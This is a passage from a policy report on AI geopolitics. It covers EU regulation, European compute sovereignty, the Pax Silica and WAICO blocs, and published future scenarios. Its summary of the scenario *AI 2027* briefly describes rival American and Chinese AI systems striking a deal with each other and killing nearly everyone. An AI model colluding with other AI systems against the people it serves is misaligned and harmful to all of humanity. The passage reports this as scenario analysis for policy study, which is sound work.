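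An experiment by the American search company Perplexity also suggests that separate data is not the main cause of the political differences between models. In February 2025 it further trained DeepSeek's R1 model on about 40,000 questions covering 300 subjects that China censors. The new model discussed those subjects freely and did about as well as the original on reasoning tests. If a little extra training can remove the censorship, developers probably added much of it late in training, when they teach a model how to respond. The political differences would then reflect policy, and anyone with the weights could partly reverse them.

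To satisfy the Chinese censors, the example company would therefore need only a Chinese version of its existing model, with different final training and filters. That would be technically simple, though some of its staff and customers elsewhere would object.

### Whether companies follow European rules worldwide

Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It can happen because a global company finds it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than to make several, or because other governments copy the rules. AI seems well suited to the first route because training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive. If the EU requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, everyone who uses the model benefits from the test.

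Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits this prediction. Most of the relevant developers signed the Code of Practice, and its safety work applies to models they sell everywhere. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, signed a second code, on marking AI-generated content. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI already puts two kinds of hidden mark in its output and plans to extend them to more types of content. But the EU's rules do not fully explain these practices, because several American developers published safety frameworks before the AI Act required anything of them, and California now requires one too.

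Meta refused to sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta and Chinese developers still have to obey the act. The delayed launches are also evidence against the effect, because a company that withholds a feature from Europe does not need to change it for users elsewhere. An online service can do this easily by checking where a customer is and switching off the feature there.

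The evidence on whether governments copy the EU's rules is also mixed. Brazil is working on a bill that sorts AI systems by risk and bans the most dangerous uses, much like the AI Act, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" systems. The Diplomat (2025) adds that rules spread through technical standards, procurement and cloud contracts, often faster than through treaties. But the American states set their threshold at ten times the EU's and left most everyday uses of AI out of their frontier laws. The EU has postponed its own high-risk rules, so other governments cannot yet see how they work.

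*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes international AI regulation, but that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement. After the American midterm elections, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with the new Congress would be a chance to discuss global rules, though she expected it to take time. In AI, the Brussels effect is strongest where compliance changes the model itself or how it is tested, because those costs are hard to divide by region, and weakest for individual features, which a company can leave out of its European product.

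## Europe's attempt to build its own AI supply

The EU can set conditions for the AI that foreign companies sell in Europe, but it can't make those companies, or their governments, keep supplying it. Since February 2025 the European Commission has been planning large computing centres under European control, and in June 2026 it proposed laws that would steer public contracts towards European suppliers. By December 2026 the EU had neither chosen who would build the centres nor passed the laws.

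### What the EU buys from others

The EU depends on foreign suppliers most heavily for chips, most of which are designed by American companies and made by TSMC. The EU's first Chips Act, passed in 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030. Two years later the European Court of Auditors noted that the Commission expected a share of only 11.7 percent. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with three European companies, but it will make chips for cars and industrial equipment.

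The American government has already planned once to ration Europe's supply of advanced chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, would have capped shipments to 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland and Portugal.

European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent by 2022, according to Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rest. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Cecilia Rikap, an economist who studies these three companies, compares the cloud to a supermarket where customers rent computers, software, data and AI models but never receive the code. A company that leaves an American cloud therefore has to replace dozens of services in addition to the servers.

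Applications show the same pattern. The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT products and services, most of which have little to do with AI so far.

### ASML, and who controls it

Chip-making machines are the exception, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML.

The Dutch government controls most of this leverage. EU law provides a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each member state decides on its own export licences and can add controls for reasons of public security. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. In 2023, under American pressure, it also began to require licences for some older machines, without needing the Commission's consent.

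The European Commission can restrict exports under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law for answering economic pressure, but only after a qualified majority of member states agrees that a foreign government is coercing the EU. The United States also has some control over exports of ASML's most advanced machines, because ASML makes their light source in San Diego and American export law can cover foreign products with American parts.

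Europe would find it hard to use ASML against the United States. Banning ASML's sales to TSMC or Intel would reduce the supply of chips that Europeans themselves buy. The ban would also work slowly, because factories could keep using their existing machines, at least until those needed parts or repairs. An American order to switch off a model, by contrast, takes effect the same day. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, recommends that the EU map its dependencies in chips and set up a way to coordinate its leverage across member states.

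### The gigafactories

The largest European project is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", computing centres big enough to train and run very large models. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened the competition to build them on 30 July 2026. It measures their size in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful comparable site in the EU today, has about 24,000. The table gives the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

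| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in the first phase, H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size at full scale, H100 equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Private consortia, not the EU, must finance construction of the sites, which EuroHPC expects to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. Public authorities promise to buy computing time once the sites are running. The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 percent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, and member states must at least match it. For a large site, a consortium would therefore have to spend almost €6 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU.

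If every site received the maximum, the EU and the member states would together spend about €10 billion, and EuroHPC expects private investors to add more than €20 billion. But Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only €1 billion of the EU's money is in the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the post-2027 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted.

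The tender defines sovereignty mainly as control over the site. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium, qualified staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and foreign law must not give anyone access to the data. Each consortium should have a European software system working within four years of opening. The tender only encourages the use of European chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure American ones.

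The rules are looser for large customers. An American cloud company can rent much of a gigafactory and resell the capacity. Its services may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen the final users. Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the companies with enough demand to make a site profitable are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which such companies hold a dominant position. EuroHPC barred them from leading a consortium but allowed them to be customers.

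The competition has run late. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December. It had received none at the time, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because they often submit large bids in the last few days, and an earlier informal call drew 77 proposals. EuroHPC has since given bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bidders for the large sites have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). They include a Spanish consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander,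 the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing.

EuroHPC plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. At full scale, the seven would together have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, according to Epoch AI. One large gigafactory would have 9 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and all seven would have 55 percent. When the Commission announced the plan in February 2025, the world's largest data centre had 200,000, so a large gigafactory would have been half its size.

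### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 as part of its Technological Sovereignty Package. The package also includes a second Chips Act, which would support advanced chip design and manufacturing, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states must approve both laws, which usually takes more than a year.

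The cloud act would sort providers that serve the public sector into four levels. At level 1, a provider must keep its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. Level 2 also requires operating staff to be in the EU and foreign-owned providers to protect their services from foreign sanctions and trade controls. Level 3 requires European ownership, with exceptions for approved countries. Level 4 allows no exceptions and also requires control over the software.

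A country qualifies for the level 3 exception only if, among other things, it cannot force providers to disrupt their services. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the United States would not qualify. But most public bodies might never need level 3, because each member state would assess the risks and choose the levels for sensitive sectors such as energy, health and defence. Hospitals in neighbouring countries could therefore face different rules on using the same American cloud.

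The act would also give bidders credit for using European technology, but the suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120, so a European company would win only if its offer was already close to the best. To speed up construction, each member state would have to designate a zone where data centres get permits within 12 months. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). American-owned data centres would presumably count towards that goal.

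### Mistral as a test case

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's strongest candidate for a frontier developer. Its best model, Large 4, trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 39 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, so Europeans can get a stronger open-weight model from China.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in funding. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML for a stake of about 11 percent, while Anthropic raised $13 billion. Mistral also depends on American hardware. Its first large computing centre, announced in June 2025 for a site south of Paris, was designed around 18,000 Nvidia chips. But access to chips is probably not its main problem, because Chinese developers face tighter restrictions and have built better models.

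Customers often choose Mistral because it gives them more control. The bank BNP Paribas runs Mistral's models on its own computers, the shipping company CMA CGM uses them in logistics and customer service, and the carmaker Stellantis has worked with Mistral on an in-car assistant. Such jobs rarely need the world's best model. Mistral shows that a European developer can win business without being at the frontier, but this is not evidence that Europe could replace frontier models for difficult programming or cyber defence.

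### The EU's share of computing power in 2030

The EU's share of world AI computing power will probably fall even if it finishes its projects on time. A rough calculation for the end of 2030 rests on these assumptions:

- The world had 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives this as a minimum.
- The total grew 3.3-fold during 2025, its average yearly rate since 2022, so companies added about 10.5 million that year.
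- The amount added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024, and nobody retires old chips.
- The EU started with 5 percent, or 750,000. This is generous, because CFG's figure of 5 percent is for all of Europe.
- All seven gigafactories reach their minimum full size, adding 600,000.
- The campus at Sines in Portugal, which Microsoft uses, adds the 470,000 that Epoch AI projects for September 2027.
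- Nobody builds anything else in the EU.

The world would add 26 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and about 2.5 times as many each year after that, reaching 1,025 million in 2030, for a total of about 1.7 billion. The EU would have 1.82 million, or 0.1 percent of that. To keep its 5 percent share, it would need about 85 million, 142 times the gigafactories' combined minimum.

The last assumption is certainly wrong, so 0.1 percent is a minimum. In a more generous case, the EU triples the electrical capacity of its AI data centres by 2030 and fills them with new chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at one site doubles every seven months and the record for electrical power doubles every ten months. These rates imply that computing power per watt grows about sixfold in five years. The EU would then have about 13.4 million H100 equivalents.

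Worldwide growth in AI computing could also slow, because at Epoch AI's rate AI would need about 19 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, even with better chips. The table therefore includes a case in which yearly additions grow only 1.5-fold.

| EU share at the end of 2030 | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Additions grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories and Sines only | 0.1% | 0.8% |
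| Tripled capacity with new chips | 0.8% | 6% |

The EU holds its share only if it builds quickly while the rest of the world slows down.

### How independent Europe should be

Supporters of full independence want European suppliers at every layer. The EuroStack proposal of 2025 comes closest to this. It would cost an estimated €300 billion over ten years, ten times the planned investment in gigafactories. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* calls technological dependence a "strategic liability", and the June order made that argument easier to accept. But money alone would not quickly produce a European Nvidia or TSMC.

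Independence for critical uses would cost much less. Governments, hospitals and power grids need reliable systems more than they need a large share of the world's chips. A large gigafactory running at 40 percent of its peak eight-bit speed could complete about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to train a model somewhat larger than the one in the previous section's example. That model would be less capable than the best models of 2030, but no foreign government could switch it off. Relying on American chips at the site would be less risky than relying on an American model, because installed chips keep working after a government bans new sales.

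Others would rely on allies, with safeguards. The EU does this by signing Pax Silica and arranging chip supplies with Nvidia, and CFG suggests spreading the risk through partnerships with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary of state for economic affairs, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", according to Axios. Mistral's scores partly support his criticism, because countries that each fund a weaker copy of the same product could all end up behind.

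A Chinese academic reached a similar conclusion, arguing that middle powers will depend on one of the two leaders anyway and that Beijing should make its products "indispensable" to them (reported in Wang, 2026, *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*). Both critics speak for a supplier's interests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, calls the gigafactories' computing power a "strategic necessity", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The Commission defines sovereignty as the ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies. Europe could achieve that in some layers without matching American output.

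The cheapest option is to adopt good open-weight models from any country. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely through their economies, not by inventing it. A European hospital can run a Chinese model on its own servers, and neither the Chinese nor the US government can take that copy away. The hospital would still need chips to run the model, checks for political bias and security flaws, and a new source of updates if the developer stopped publishing them.

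## Pax Silica and WAICO: two blocs and the countries between them

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, now each have a group of partner countries. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 to spread AI skills and technology, mainly in the developing world. Many governments want their economies to be free to use both American and Chinese technology, as a hospital can when it runs a Chinese model on American chips. American officials object to countries joining both groups, but Kazakhstan has done so and Singapore is considering it.

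### What Pax Silica's members sign

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Nine more parties signed at a summit in Washington in June 2026. ITIF, a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

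The declaration mostly covers the lower layers of the AI stack, from mines and power supplies to chip factories and data centres. Its members agree to coordinate policies and reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that a supplier could use as a threat. At the launch, the State Department did not name China as the target. It called the partnership "positive-sum" and "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI and chip*. By June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) described the aim as reducing dependence on China.

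Members of Pax Silica hope to gain investment, factory jobs and a place in American supply chains. When India joined, some observers in India expected a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip industry (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The State Department maintained that Pax Silica was more about AI than chips.

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them in general terms to wider access to AI and better digital infrastructure. At least ten of them had not signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

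### What WAICO offers

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica therefore did not prompt the project, although IAPP's *A view from DC* presents WAICO as an apparent response to it. The rivalry may still have influenced WAICO's final form.

Ministers and envoys from 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries followed, including Iran and Vietnam, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Of the 37 members, 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the members have nearly half of the world's population. That looks too high, since their populations add up to about 40 percent. China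 alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

Under the agreement, a council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the council can admit other states and international bodies as observers. The organisation's main tasks are to train people and support joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations' work on AI. The organisation had not settled its leadership when it was founded.

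Countries don't need to join WAICO to get Chinese technology. Anyone can download China's open-weight models, and China lends and gives money for AI projects outside the organisation. The research lab AidData found such projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, more than twice WAICO's membership. Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh, which haven't joined, are among the largest recipients.

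WAICO membership gives a government a seat in members' discussions of standards. Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. Training is one plausible way, because officials who learn to build public services on Qwen or DeepSeek will probably find it easier to keep using those models than to switch.

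| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Basis | non-binding declaration | agreement establishing an international organisation |
| First signatories | 7 | 29 |
| Later total | 25 | 37 |
| Who can join | partners the United States trusts | any state |
| Main subject | chips, minerals, energy and data centres | training, joint research and uses of AI |
| Double membership | American officials object | open to members of other groups |

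### The letter telling countries to choose

In mid-August 2026 Reuters reported on an undated internal draft of a State Department letter about double membership. The Jerusalem Post republished the article as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*. The draft was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote. It called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" and said a country that signed could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China.

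Reuters could not establish when the department planned to send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". El-Taher (2026), in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations*, also describes a letter that had not yet been sent and was not binding on anyone.

No later report shows that the letter was sent, but the department has since taken much the same position in public. In October it told the Associated Press that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision (Chan and Tang, 2026, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*). The word "substantively" might mean that a country could join WAICO and still be a trusted partner if it did little there.

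The threatened penalty is exclusion. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that excluded countries would lose access to AI investment opportunities reserved for members. Much of Pax Silica's investment is still to come, so it is hard for a government to judge how much it would lose.

Some supporters of Pax Silica doubt that the demand is wise. The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the initiative "good" and "overdue" in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances* (2026). But he notes that many governments already fear depending too much on the United States, and asks why they should bet on policies that may not outlast President Trump.

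China opposes making countries choose between the two blocs, an easy position for it to take because it has more to gain from countries joining both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out that the United States already has a strong network of allies, while China has to win over other countries to build a coalition. He calls the countries that both powers want "swing countries".

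### Kazakhstan, a member of both

Kazakhstan joined both groups. It became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica in June, as Kemelova (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*. Three weeks later the same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

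Kazakhstan has reasons to want both partners. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity but does not make advanced chips. Chan and Tang report that a 2026 agreement involving Nvidia could bring it up to $10 billion for a cluster of data centres. Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* adds that the country wants to help write the rules. The day after the signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev argued at the Shanghai conference that countries should not just consume AI made by others.

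Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, thinks this leaves the country in a "very precarious spot". The United States could expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, and the Nvidia project would then be vulnerable because advanced American chips need export licences. But the United States would also lose a source of minerals outside China, and securing such sources is one of Pax Silica's aims. Kazakhstan still had both partnerships in early November, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026).

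### Singapore, a founding member with an invitation from China

Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and Anthropic is opening an office there. The country also uses Chinese technology. AI Singapore, its national AI programme, built a version of its Sea-Lion language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen.

China has invited Singapore to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, told Parliament on 9 September that the government would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China and international partners, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). The government was still considering the invitation in late October, so the leaked letter had not settled the matter.

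Teo mainly wanted AI systems to work together across borders, because separate standards would make business harder for Singapore's companies. 何 reports two scholars' views on joining WAICO. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, thinks membership could give Singapore more influence over standards if WAICO proves independent and effective. Miguel Alberto Gomez, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, sees membership as a way to obtain technology that Singapore cannot develop and to rely less on the United States. Analysts warn that joining could lead the United States to impose technology sanctions.

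Seven of the 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica. ASEAN has no common position on either group. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, notes in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that China and the United States are now more willing to apply pressure in public, though the pressure itself is not new. Indonesia, a WAICO member with large nickel reserves, wants to keep its options open. Mari Pangestu, an economic adviser to its government, said the country should be able to belong to both groups and "choose the best system".

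Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not guarantee its supply of chips in November 2026. After the American rule on renting chips took effect, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand while it worked out how to comply. seldon.report's *26 November 2026* (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* article, adds that lenders withheld about $500 million from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. The Commerce Department also blacklisted seven entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Megaspeed, according to seldon.report's *24 November 2026* (2026).

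Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, and Thailand belongs to neither, so membership does not explain why the restrictions covered these four countries. A much better explanation is that Chinese developers had been renting chips in all of them. If the United States later exempted Pax Silica members from licensing, membership in that bloc would become far more valuable.

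### The EU and Saudi Arabia

The EU attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest and signed the declaration at the second, in June 2026. No EU member state has joined WAICO, but two candidates for EU membership, Serbia and Georgia, have joined.

Signing the Pax Silica declaration fits some of the EU's sovereignty plans better than others. The EU and the United States both want sources of rare earths outside China, so they can share the cost of mines and refineries. They disagree about cloud services, because the European Commission wants public bodies to rely less on American companies, while American officials want Europeans to keep buying from them. Since the declaration is not binding, the EU can cooperate on minerals without giving up its cloud law, but it gains no right to American chips or models.

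Large European countries without a frontier developer have limited alternatives. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that Britain and Germany may have to align with the United States to get data centres and chips. Even then, they say, access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

Saudi Arabia uses both Chinese and American AI technology and has not joined WAICO. In September 2026 the Saudi AI company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Japan, a founding member of Pax Silica, may also use technology from both countries. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects it to accept cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

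### Which countries do AI research together

Research ties between countries take years to build, much longer than governments need to sign a declaration. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, measured these ties across 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 by counting how often researchers in each pair of countries wrote papers together and how often they cited each other.

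Raw counts of joint papers favour countries that publish a lot. In 2021, for example, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italian colleagues and 52 with Tunisian ones. But papers with France made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5 percent of Italy's, so the tie mattered more to Tunisia.

To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks, each country kept roughly the same number of partners and the same total of joint papers, but the links between particular countries were random. They then calculated a score for each pair:

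z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A score of zero means two countries work together as much as expected for their size. Gallo and colleagues called a tie significant if its average score for 2017 to 2021 was above 2.

By this measure the United States had 46 significant partners on four continents. China had 17, mostly neighbours or countries with close historical ties, such as Pakistan and Vietnam, although it had about as many international collaborations in total as the United States. The tie between China and the United States was not significant, and it had weakened since 2000 because their joint work grew more slowly than their size would predict. Even so, the two countries have written more AI papers together since 2008 than any other pair.

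Gallo and colleagues also traced how the 30 countries with the most AI papers moved towards or away from each power between 2000 and 2021:

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands |
| Towards China, with no clear trend for the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
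| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The last row hardly matches the diplomatic groups. Singapore and South Korea helped found Pax Silica, India joined later, and Taiwan attended the first summit. None of the five countries in the row has joined WAICO. Their governments may have signed with the United States for security reasons while their researchers found more partners in China, whose output of papers was growing fast.

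The table shows changes, so a country that moved away from the United States may still work with it a great deal. India, for instance, still had a significant tie with the United States at the end of the period. Some placements also depend on the correction used for random variation. With a different correction, Australia moved towards both powers, and Russia and Saudi Arabia moved away from the United States. Britain and Germany kept the same placements.

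A larger limitation is that the study's AI papers stop at 2021, before the chip controls, ChatGPT and both diplomatic groups. The study shows that research ties were already weakening in relative terms before governments restricted AI chips, but not how the restrictions affected them. It also leaves out companies' unpublished work, which has become more important since 2021.

### Blocs or declarations

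García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, considers neither group a settled bloc yet. The lack of binding duties does not rule out a bloc, because CoCom had no treaty either. But CoCom had shared lists of forbidden goods and a veto over exceptions, and Pax Silica has neither. Reuters reports that the United States wants Pax Silica to lead to joint export controls, which would make it more like CoCom if members adopted them.

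For now, American export law imposes most of the restrictions that a bloc would. It applies to chips made in Taiwan and data centres in Malaysia whether or not those governments have signed an agreement. WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica but requires less of its members, since none of its stated aims obliges them to avoid American technology. Reuters reports that China is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which could weaken WAICO's appeal by removing part of what attracts poorer countries to Chinese AI.

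The United States and China also continue to deal with each other. A photograph in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026) shows Trump visiting Xi in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the two governments held talks in Chengdu that covered the distillation of AI models. They have also bargained over chips and rare earths, with truces that last only months. These contacts make a complete break less likely, but so far they have produced temporary deals and no shared rules for AI.

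In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common AI rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO could easily set such rules and standards, because China is outside the first and the United States is outside the second.

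## Published scenarios of a divided AI world, and how large the gaps could grow

Membership of Pax Silica or WAICO does not determine how far apart the regions will be in five or ten years. Several groups of researchers have written scenarios of that future, some as stories with dated events and some as general descriptions. They disagree mostly about how long a lead in AI can last. A short calculation helps test their assumptions.

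### Five futures from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios that start in mid-2025 and mostly end between 2028 and 2032. CFG varied whether AI speeds up AI research and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings. CFG included some less likely scenarios because it wanted to help officials test their policies.

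| Future | What the result depends on | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | extra computing power stops producing much better models | investment stalls | remains a rival, but the race loses importance | catches up using open models |
| Big AI | computing power decides who leads, and American chip controls hold | five companies dominate | more than a year behind by early 2027 | has a competitive developer, or loses American services |
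| Arms Race | neither power can check what the other is training | leads through a secret state project | steals American models and catches up for a time | depends on the United States, or becomes a third bloc |
| Diplomacy | an AI incident frightens governments into cooperating | limits releases jointly with China | limits releases jointly with the United States | hosts safety research and, in one ending, joins a treaty |
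| Takeoff | AI automates AI research | slightly ahead | close behind, with open models | adopts other countries' models |

Europe's position varies most in Big AI. In one ending, the United States bans the open release of large models, and a European company trains a competitive model on its own new computing cluster in Europe. In the other, the American ban also stops cloud companies abroad from hosting the training of large open models, so European developers lose their computing power. American companies later suspend their services in the EU during a dispute over regulation. The result depends on whether the United States can control computing in Europe.

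In *Arms Race*, Chinese agents steal an American company's model weights in 2027. China catches up by June but soon falls behind again, because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks the practical knowledge of the people who built the models. Soviet engineers had the same two problems with IBM's designs.

### *AI 2027*

CFG's advisers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. With three co-authors, they published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of an AI race, in April 2025. The five extrapolated trends, ran war games and asked experts for comments. Because Kokotajlo and Lifland were involved in both CFG's work and *AI 2027*, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent works would be.

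In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research. China's leading developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when the Chinese government begins to centralize the country's AI work around the company. Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, but China has too few chips to take the lead. By late 2027 AI does most of the research, and the United States must decide whether to keep racing or slow down to check that its systems are safe. If it keeps racing, the American and Chinese AI systems strike a deal with each other and eventually kill nearly everyone. If it slows down, it keeps its lead and reaches a settlement with China. European governments have little influence in either ending and learn late that the United States has been showing them outdated models.

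The story depends on AI making AI research many times faster. A lead of a few months then becomes a very large difference in capability, which is why both governments take such risks. If research continued at its normal speed, a six-month lead would matter much less, and stealing one model would nearly close the gap.

### How the dated predictions have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, compared *AI 2027* with events. It found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the jump from automated programming to superhuman AI would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, not during 2027.

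The predictions about China have been less accurate. In both *AI 2027* and CFG's Arms Race, the Chinese government merges its companies' AI work in 2026. In December, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing in public. CFG also expected Chinese developers to stop publishing weights by late 2026. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, but Moonshot still publishes those of its best model. A secret project could exist in either country, although a merger of all China's leading developers would be hard to hide.

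CFG's other futures also have a mixed record:

- In Plateau, progress has nearly stopped by late 2026. In Amazon's tests, however, GPT-6 Astra completed more than four times as many Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks as GPT-5.5, a model of the previous generation.
- Big AI includes delays to the gigafactories, which did happen. But its better ending has the first one almost finished in 2027, and EuroHPC won't choose the builders until early that year. The White House also turns against open-weight models in this future, whereas American companies released several in autumn 2026.
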